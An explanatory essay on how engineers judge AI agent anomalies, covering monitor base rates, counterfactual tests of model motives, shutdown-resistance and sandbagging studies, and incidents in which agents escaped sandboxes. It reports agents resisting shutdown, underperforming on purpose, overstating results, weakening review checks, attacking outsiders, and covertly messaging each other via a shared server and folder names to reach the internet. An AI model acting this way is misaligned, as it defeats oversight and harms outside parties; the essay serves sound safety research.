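Computer security faced the same problem long before AI companies did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a system that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intruders. Even a detector that catches all 20 will also raise about 10,000 false alarms if it wrongly flags 1% of the other records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 of those other records. When intrusions are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and raising a good detection rate to a perfect one barely changes it.

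AI companies now monitor their agents on a similar scale. In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that checks its internal coding agents (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A language model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Over five months the system covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

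If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about one run in 20,000, and less often outside deliberate tests. That is the rate among all runs, but an engineer judging an anomaly needs to know what share of such anomalies prove dangerous. To estimate that share, engineers would need OpenAI to publish how many of the 1,000 alerts were real and how serious they were. The company also says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but those cases were obvious enough for a person to notice.

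*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, reports two kinds of severe misbehaviour, each at more than 300 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. Transluce had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions and a second model challenge every severe verdict. In about 1.9% of sessions, there was a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its own work, for example by merging code without the required review. In 1.8%, the agent severely overstated what it had achieved. The two projects looked for different things, used different thresholds for severity and covered different users, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's agents behave better.

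A collection of incidents does not give a base rate unless it also reports how many runs they were drawn from. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, catalogues cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 2026 it held 44 cases, of which 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from published documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR does not give the number of runs, so such behaviour could be common or very rare.

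The way the cases were selected makes the number even harder to interpret. METR's evaluations had produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it kept only the most interesting. Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, supplied 21 of the 24 public cases. This may be because Anthropic publishes more detail, and it is not evidence that its models misbehave more. No agent in the catalogue managed to disable a monitor or erase its traces, but an agent that did so would be less likely to appear in a catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

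The catalogue is more useful for learning what dangerous behaviour looks like. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive. This roughly indicates how often deception appears in serious incidents, though METR's preference for interesting cases probably inflates the figure. To get a likelihood ratio, an engineer would also need to know how often harmless anomalies contain something that looks like deception, which a list of incidents cannot provide.

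### What a count of zero shows

OpenAI's zero at the top level does carry information, and there is a simple way to work out how much. Suppose each run has a probability p of containing a top-level event. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper limit on the rate after zero events in n trials the rule of three. For 20 million runs with no events, the limit is about one in 6.7 million.

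Even if that limit is correct, it would allow three top-level events in the next 20 million runs. It also assumes that the monitor would have recognised every such event. If the monitor recognises only half, the limit doubles. If a model could scheme in a way that the monitor never recognises, finding zero events sets no limit on that kind of scheming. The formula also treats runs as independent, but millions of runs by the same few models on similar tasks may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

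A count of zero also covers only the settings that someone monitored. Tarre reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic went unmonitored, but 0.1% of 20 million runs is 20,000. The unmonitored runs came mainly from bespoke or local setups, where conditions may be unusual. The count also excluded agents working outside internal coding.

The count also may not hold for newer models, because it describes those that OpenAI used in the five months before March 2026. In July 2026, newer OpenAI models broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

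An engineer's own record of zero dangerous cases is usually much weaker evidence. If a team has investigated 60 anomalies of some kind and found all of them harmless, up to 5% of such anomalies could still be dangerous. Setting the base rate to zero would be a mistake, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change the engineer's mind. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary dangerous case and one imaginary harmless case to the record. The base rate is then 1 in 62, or 1.6%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 500 would raise the probability of danger to 89%.

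### Choosing comparable cases

"Anomalies of this kind" is vague because any one anomaly belongs to many groups. The case of the supposedly isolated agent that contacted a code-hosting site could be grouped with all anomalies, unexpected network connections, surprising jumps in score, or oddities from that particular model. Each group may have a different base rate. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

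Bar-Hillel asked people to estimate the chance that a doctoral student in sociology is a man, at a university where 80% of doctoral students in the social sciences are men and 70% of students in the sociology department are women. The median answer from 117 respondents was 55%, halfway between the two rates for men, 80% and 30%. But these figures don't determine the answer. Someone would have to count the men and women among the doctoral students in sociology.

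Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases. Bar-Hillel notes that in the cab problem, the mix of cabs in the part of town where the accident happened should replace the citywide mix, if the local mix is known. If it is only estimated, the citywide mix should still have some weight. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), another reply to Koehler, also stresses this interaction between a base rate's precision and the group it describes, and accepts that a probability may sometimes have no single value.

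An engineer can combine the danger rate for a broad group of anomalies with the rate for a narrow one by treating the broad rate as a number of imaginary earlier cases. Suppose 1% of all anomalies are dangerous, but 2 of the 5 from a new training environment were. If the engineer counts the broad rate as 20 cases, the combined estimate is (0.2 + 2)/(20 + 5), or about 9%. If it counts as 100 cases, the estimate is about 3%. The number of imaginary cases should be small if environments differ greatly and large if they are similar, but with little data, choosing it remains a guess.

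Using separate base rates can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose 900 of the engineer's 1,000 anomalies come from long-established systems and include 1 of the 10 dangers, while the other 100 come from a new environment and include the remaining 9. If the engineer uses the stricter threshold from the earlier table for the established systems and the looser one for the new environment, they should expect about 9 hits and 36 false alarms, compared with 8 hits and 99 false alarms under a single threshold. The improvement comes from using information about where each anomaly came from, not from reading transcripts more accurately.

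Engineers have to avoid counting the same fact twice. If they take the base rate from anomalies with an unexpected outside connection, that rate already accounts for the connection, so they can't also use the connection as evidence. They can still use details that set this connection apart from the others, such as the file that the agent fetched.

When it's unclear which group of cases should supply the base rate, an engineer can try several and see whether the choice matters. With a likelihood ratio of 8, raising the base rate from 0.1% to 10% raises the chance of danger from under 1% to almost half, so the engineer needs either a better base rate or stronger evidence. With a ratio of 500, the chance of danger is at least a third even at a base rate of 0.1%.

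### Strong evidence of a rare event

Strong evidence can outweigh a low base rate. A base rate of 1% already accounts for how rarely such anomalies are dangerous, so an engineer who also uses that rarity to dismiss the evidence counts it twice. After finding evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 500, an engineer cannot reasonably dismiss the anomaly just because 99% of anomalies are harmless, since most of those harmless anomalies did not look like this one.

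In the 1960s Ward Edwards and other psychologists also reported this error, finding that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Participants typically saw a sample and judged which of two populations it came from, and their answers were less extreme than Bayes' rule required. Bar-Hillel doubts that this shows people are generally cautious, and points out that an experimenter can produce too much revision or too little by changing how strong the evidence is relative to the base rate. People who go mainly by how convincing a case looks will overreact to weak signs of a rare danger, and may still underreact to overwhelming statistical evidence if the transcript looks unremarkable.

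An engineer should be wary of a likelihood ratio based on an impression. If half of dangerous anomalies show a warning sign, claiming a ratio of 500 requires knowing that no more than one harmless anomaly in 1,000 shows it, and few teams have examined 1,000 harmless anomalies closely enough to know. A team that has checked 300 harmless anomalies and never seen the sign can conclude only, by the rule of three, that up to 1% might show it. The ratio could then be as low as 50, which would raise a 1% base rate to about 34%, instead of the 83% that a ratio of 500 would give.

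## Finding out what caused the anomaly

Once an engineer has confirmed that an anomaly happened as recorded, the next step is to find its cause. The likelihood ratios so far have compared only two possibilities, dangerous and harmless. In practice, an investigation starts with several specific possible causes, which can look identical in a transcript but need different fixes.

### Rival causes and what they predict

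At least seven causes could explain why the sandboxed agent's score jumped while the network log listed a connection to a code-hosting site.

| Possible cause | What the engineer should find if it is the true one |
|---|---|
| Logging fault | A separate record of the traffic shows no such connection |
| Misconfiguration | Ordinary software on the same machine can also reach the internet, with no model running |
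| Broken task | Nobody can solve the task as written, and the connections stop once someone repairs it |
| Ambiguous instruction | The connections stop once the instructions plainly rule out outside sites |
| Confusion | The model misdescribes its situation, and its mistakes hurt its score as often as they help |
| Reward hacking | The connections are common where looking up answers raises the score and rare where it doesn't |
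| Deliberate deception | The model's report leaves out the connection, especially when the prompt suggests that nobody will check |

An anomaly can also have more than one cause. For example, a misconfiguration may give an agent network access, and the agent may use that access because it has a habit of looking up answers. Correcting the setting would stop the connections but leave the habit in place.

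An observation helps to identify the cause only if some possible explanations make it more likely than others do. For example, if the model wrote "I need to find the missing file" before connecting, an ambiguous instruction, confusion and reward hacking would all explain that about equally well. Engineers can often get better evidence from a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature of the situation and rerun it.

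Suppose the engineer adds a plain ban on outside sites, and guesses that the agent would still connect to one in 5% of runs if ambiguity was the cause, and in 60% if training had rewarded looking up answers. If the agent then makes no connection in five reruns, that result is (0.95/0.40)⁵, or about 76, times as probable if ambiguity was the cause. But if the 60% guess should have been 30%, the result is less than 5 times as probable.

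The engineer also needs to know how often the anomaly occurs when nothing has changed. If it occurs in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 reruns, even if the change had no effect.

### Model incrimination

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) imagine a company catching its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. This looks like scheming, but the agent may only have made a mistake. They call working out which it was "model incrimination", and they practised it on openly available models that did worrying things without being told to.

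The investigators first check that the model is actually responding to the feature that makes its behaviour worrying. They then read many transcripts, including the chain of thought, to see how the model describes its situation, and list possible motives. The chain of thought is not always reliable, so at this stage they use it only to form hypotheses.

Next they change the prompt or the environment in ways that should produce different results depending on which hypothesis is correct. They also read the new transcripts to check whether the change altered the model's account of its situation as intended. Finally, because nobody can look up the true cause, they check whether methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way agree. *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, condenses this process into two steps, reading and then testing, and applies them in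 six test environments.

In the most detailed case, the researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to track an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning to the email.

| Change to the situation | Runs in which Kimi disclosed the problem |
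|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains only mundane material | 0% |
| Ethical content removed (the product tracks vehicles, not people) | 35% |
| No mention that the work is automated and rarely checked | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Prompt warns that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
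| Several of these factors removed together | about 3% |

The 0% result shows that Kimi was responding to the troubling file and doesn't add warnings to every email. The fall to 35% suggests that ethical concern was a major cause, but not the only one, since some runs still contained a disclosure. A wish to protect the company seems to have hardly mattered, since telling the model that disclosure would hurt the company made little difference.

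The recipient also mattered. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. If Kimi had been trying to hold the company to account, the rates for the reporter and the regulator should have been among the highest. Singh and colleagues conclude that it was mainly protecting people about to make a financial decision. They call ethical concern the largest single driver, but removing the ethical content lowered disclosure by 30 percentage points, while switching the recipient from investors to landlords lowered it by 54. The changes an investigator tries therefore partly determine which cause looks largest.

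Kimi gave inconsistent answers when asked why it made the edits. The notes it had to write justifying each edit cited investor protection in all the disclosing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When the researchers made it rank its motives, human rights most often came first. An engineer who relied on the notes alone would have underrated the ethical content of its answers.

Testing one factor at a time can also miss a cause, because stronger causes can mask its effect. In the original setting, moving the company to Sweden lowered disclosure by only 6 points, which could have been chance. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, including the hint that the email was misleading, the same move cut disclosure from 19% to 3%.

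Several questions remained open. In a related scenario about people forced to relocate, a general assurance that the operations were lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, but one that cited specific laws cut it only to 46%, and the researchers don't know why. They did not separately test whether Kimi thought it was following instructions. They also had no principled measure of how well they understood the behaviour, though they suggest using an explanation to predict the results of new experiments. *Model Incrimination* reports no good evidence that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, believes it is defying the user when it takes shortcuts in its tasks, but confounding factors kept the researchers from ruling this out.

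### How a changed prompt can mislead

In another of the experiments, a model about to take an arithmetic test finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, its developers will remove some of its knowledge and not deploy it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Its chain of thought was full of uncertainty about whether the user wanted a low score, so the apparent self-preservation may have been an attempt to do what the user wanted. When Singh and colleagues rewrote the materials to remove the suggestion that the user wanted a low score, the rate fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3.

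They could easily have missed this. They first added a sentence explaining that the aim was to measure the model's maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In the transcripts, R1 quoted the new sentence and then gave more weight to the document. An engineer who looked only at the rates would have concluded that ambiguity explained less than half of the behaviour, and might have attributed the rest to self-preservation.

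An edit can also introduce a new influence on the model's behavior. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by reading the file that contained the answer. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a formal assessment reduced cheating to 56.5%. But the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and made the effect of the formal setting look smaller than it was.

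These two errors could lead to false alarms or wrong remedies. Engineers can also miss a real risk if they remove the trigger for a dangerous motive and take the improvement as proof that the motive was never there. One of the edits that stopped R1 from underperforming moved the threat into a list of revisions and marked it as removed. The researchers meant this to show that the threat still applied but that the user hadn't intended the model to see it. If R1 took it to mean that the threat was gone, it would have stopped underperforming even if it had been trying to preserve itself. Using two quite different edits, as the researchers did, makes this mistake less likely.

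A commenter on *Why did my model do that* argued that its explanation was wrong for o3. The commenter also argued that findings about one model should not be applied to another, and that future models would increasingly get away with seeming confused. Singh and colleagues are less sure of their explanation for o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought.

Counterfactual tests can also reveal an unexpected cause. In one scenario, R1 learned from a note that someone had secretly made a test easier to keep the model from being used in weapons. R1 was then required to report anything suspicious. It concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4% when it came from a whistleblowing employee. Ethical objections to weapons would apply in both cases, so they don't explain the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude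 that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self, though they could not determine exactly what that consistency consists of.

### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known disagreement about causes began with Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Palisade, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled or altered the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction.

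Critics pointed out that a model can't both finish its task and let itself be shut down. Palisade therefore tried clearer prompts, including one stating that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Resistance fell but did not disappear. One model, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when instructed to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Resistance rose when Palisade told models that they would never run again. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the line as fiction, although the rise would also fit a survival drive.

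In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the step that triggered the shutdown. Trying to save work first counted as resistance, so their figures can't be compared directly with Palisade's.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied |
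|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two versions distinguish best between the rival causes. If Gemini had a strong drive to survive, it should have resisted being wiped whether or not it had finished its maths problems. It complied in both versions, as we would expect if it was only trying to complete its task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these three versions, in 500 runs each. By the rule of three, their true resistance rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and Gemini's as high as 0.3%.

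The researchers also ran Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than their own. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week student project, found the same pattern on a small scale. o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt, but never with prompts modelled on DeepMind's.

There was less disagreement about survival drives than the exchange suggested. In the discussion under its article, Palisade Research replied that a survival drive was only one hypothesis, and one it mostly didn't consider a good explanation. In *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025), Palisade conceded that behavioural research mostly proves that a model can do something under certain conditions, and shows less than one would like about when and why. But in February 2026 Palisade demonstrated the behaviour again on a physical robot, and in simulated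 trials explicit instructions again reduced it without eliminating it.

People disagree about whether it is dangerous for a model to avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article argued that such a model is already showing the reasoning that safety researchers fear, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. On this view, explicit instructions would suppress one such behaviour at a time and leave the reasoning intact. One of the two researchers replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because developers can override it in plain language. Their experiments support that reply for this environment, but cannot show whether it holds for tasks where nobody foresees the conflict and writes the overriding instruction.

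Someone who searches long enough can fairly easily find a prompt that removes a behaviour, so a fall to zero in the behaviour's rate is weak evidence about its cause unless a rival explanation predicted a different result. The test of shutdown after the task is persuasive because a model with a survival drive should still resist, while a model that was only trying to finish the task should not.

Later tests found similar confusion elsewhere. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated worrying scenarios as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a small forum project, reran Anthropic's scenarios in which models can blackmail or otherwise harm people to avoid replacement. Across five newer models, a clear order of priorities reduced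 harmful acts more than repeated warnings or threats did. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, never acted harmfully even in the original version. Claude's reasoning usually mentioned that it was in a test, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

All of these investigations made an alarming act look more innocent, but the UK AI Security Institute's investigation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, made one look less innocent. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, the model tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It described the people it was targeting as simulated, which suggests an innocent mistake. If it was a mistake, better information should have stopped the model.

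Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model resume its task while another program simulated the results of its commands, so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

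After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After the investigators added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%).

A simple factual mistake cannot explain this, because correcting the facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. An explicit ban changed its actions in most runs, so the model was not completely ignoring the summary. The investigators suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about training needed to check this.

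They also describe the model as engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it seemed to reach the conclusions that would let it carry on with the task. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use AI assistants have such files too. The file is about as likely to be there whether the maintainer is a human or a planted agent, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

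The investigators identified 15 such invalid arguments and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is not a good explanation. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, although a model trained mostly on simulated targets might also lean one way. Such training would not explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, when the evidence did not support it.

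Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Singh and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers also depended on how the question was worded. After cheating, it defended its own shortcut as legitimate about 80% of the time, but never when the question described the same act in the third person.

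To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 varied scenarios. Each scenario was a simulated security challenge with a permitted target. Earlier attempts had failed, and the model could attack outsiders instead.

| Model | Runs that reached an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason given in runs that stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
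| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros should be interpreted differently. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

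The improvement in newer Claude models is also hard to interpret, because they more often recognised that the scenario was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or only better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

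Much of this evidence comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which the investigators could not verify, and all of it concerns cybersecurity challenges. The comparison of the models' actions before and after the edits is more reliable, because it does not depend on the chain of thought being accurate.

In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Engineers who screen transcripts can avoid some false alarms by accepting plausible excuses in a model's chain of thought, but they will miss real problems when an excuse is false. Changing the facts an excuse depends on can reveal whether it is true.

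### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, engineers might hope to find the cause in its activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. Researchers have built tools that translate these numbers into words or recognisable concepts. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such tools help to explain behaviour.

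The researchers first built an automated system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses from a model to each prompt, picks out unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because the names in the code were misleading, and the researchers could check this by changing the names. They used the measured result of each edit as the answer key because those results are not in doubt, while the system's written explanations may be wrong.

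They then gave another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three activation-reading tools up to five times. None of them predicted the results better than the version that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after the researchers tried to improve how the predictors used the tools.

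The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma example, one tool's output indicated that the model was probably generating a number within a certain range, which helped the predictor identify the cause. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant fact or were misleading. They usually described the suspected cause and the behaviour, both of which the transcript already showed, but almost never described the connection between them.

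Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that the tools may do better on elaborate ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. They also note that companies use the tools to investigate what a model believed or to find possible problems nobody had suspected, and that the study tested neither use. Even so, they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. A surprising reading is a reason to design a counterfactual test, which can confirm or refute it.

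Engineers also have to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade many of them. If an engineer can show that a model misbehaves under one condition and stops under another, colleagues can check the result by rerunning the experiment.

### Lessons from ape language

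*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argued that research on AI scheming was too weak to support strong claims either way. It compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would arise by chance. The excitement faded after Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

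"Lessons from a Chimp" criticizes research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and using words such as "pretend" that imply human mental states. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired online into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and operated the browser. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, models did worse after the researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

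Later experiments on shutdown and sandbagging largely support this criticism. Palisade had counted its runs carefully, so its finding was more than an anecdote, but it had not isolated the cause. Summerfield and colleagues had suggested that conflicting instructions might produce the same wavering in a harmless setting, such as a choice between two desserts. Once researchers added the right controls, much of the apparent self-preservation turned out to be confusion about conflicting aims.

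The investigation of Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss on these grounds. It came from the same institute as the critique and followed much of the critique's advice by varying the evidence, comparing several models and measuring how often the behaviour occurred. The controls weakened the innocent explanation. The original attack was on a real person, so a contrived story cannot explain it.

Progress on theory and language has been slower. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that a model's motives are difficult to analyse, but they tie the term to results that could have come out differently, such as whether the invalid arguments all favour one side. Measured rates of misbehaviour also remain specific to the test. Anthropic (2026) describes its summer simulations of models from six developers as a record of what turns up when researchers actively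 look for misbehaviour, so the simulations cannot provide a base rate for ordinary use.

Summerfield and colleagues also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. The harm from missing real scheming is a reason to lower the threshold for acting, but it doesn't make scheming more probable. An engineer can reasonably halt a run over a 5% chance of deliberate deception, as long as the report states that probability.

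### When the cause is innocent

An anomaly with an innocent cause can do as much harm as a deliberate one, but it may need a different remedy. If a coding agent breaks the software that monitors it, the company loses its monitoring whether the agent was confused or scheming. If the agent was confused, the company may be able to prevent a repeat by rewriting an instruction instead of retraining the model, but it still has to repair the monitor and find out what happened while it was down.

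Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a similar point about their own reassuring result. They regard the shutdown resistance in their test as evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They don't expect their clearer instruction to prevent every form of resistance. It worked because they already knew which conflict to resolve, and developers can't foresee every conflict between instructions.

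Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 contains a conflict like the one in the shutdown test. If the agents fail to comply immediately in 16% of those ten daily conflicts, as Gemini did when given the ordinary instruction to comply, there will be about eleven failures a week. An engineer still has to work out how much harm those failures could do before attributing them to confusion and closing the investigation.

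## How real warnings are dismissed inside an organisation

Engineers can trace an anomaly to its source and still wrongly dismiss it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour, but the main record of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided is a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The company was writing about its own mistakes, so the report may leave out unflattering details.

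### The weeks before the attack

The agents worked in sandboxes and installed software from an internal server, which they all accessed with the same login. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, a sign that supposedly separate agents could exchange messages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. By then, some agents had found a flaw in the server that let them send requests through it to outside addresses. The team could have checked how many other runs used the same server, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a check or say whom the team told.

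On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for network connections that respond. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders had found the source of the alert, but did not know how much access the agents had gained. The previous evening, agents had exploited another flaw to gain administrator rights over the server, and had created two administrator accounts. Responders discovered this only eight days later. If someone had asked on June 27 what else the agents had done to the server, they might have found out just by checking its list of accounts.

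The agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and realised that someone or something had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' login and blocked the flaw, and on July 6 OpenAI reported it to the software's maker. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents had a message board, or what their communication meant. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone asked why agents with separate tasks were working together, or whether they would look for another route once this one was closed.

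Testing resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. By that afternoon they had a new message board, where they communicated by using folder names as messages. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of this activity while the first board and the internet access were available. Responders had corrected a faulty setting, but the agents kept a habit they had learned. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

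Even then, OpenAI was slow to connect the events. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It discovered its agents' likely role on July 20, while investigating a separate alert.

### What made Alibaba's engineers look again

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba also misread the first signs that an agent was breaking out of its sandbox, then corrected the mistake. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team trained ROME, a model for programming and other agent work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

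The engineers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or a break-in by an outsider. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The engineers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself, although its task instructions did not include them. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer reach back in.

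The repeated traffic prompted the second look, but its timing was better evidence of the cause. An intruder could have sent traffic at any hour, so the timing would probably not have matched the agent's activity. A tampered software package might have produced the same match if the agent had run it during a task, so it mattered that the logs also showed what the agent had done. Afterwards the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

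OpenAI's warnings recurred too, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that an agent has no innocent reason to mine cryptocurrency during a programming task, whereas an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look for weak points. Once responders had linked the port sweep to ExploitGym, the sweep could pass for normal test activity. The ROME team also saw the firewall alerts and the training logs together, while several groups at OpenAI each saw part of the evidence.

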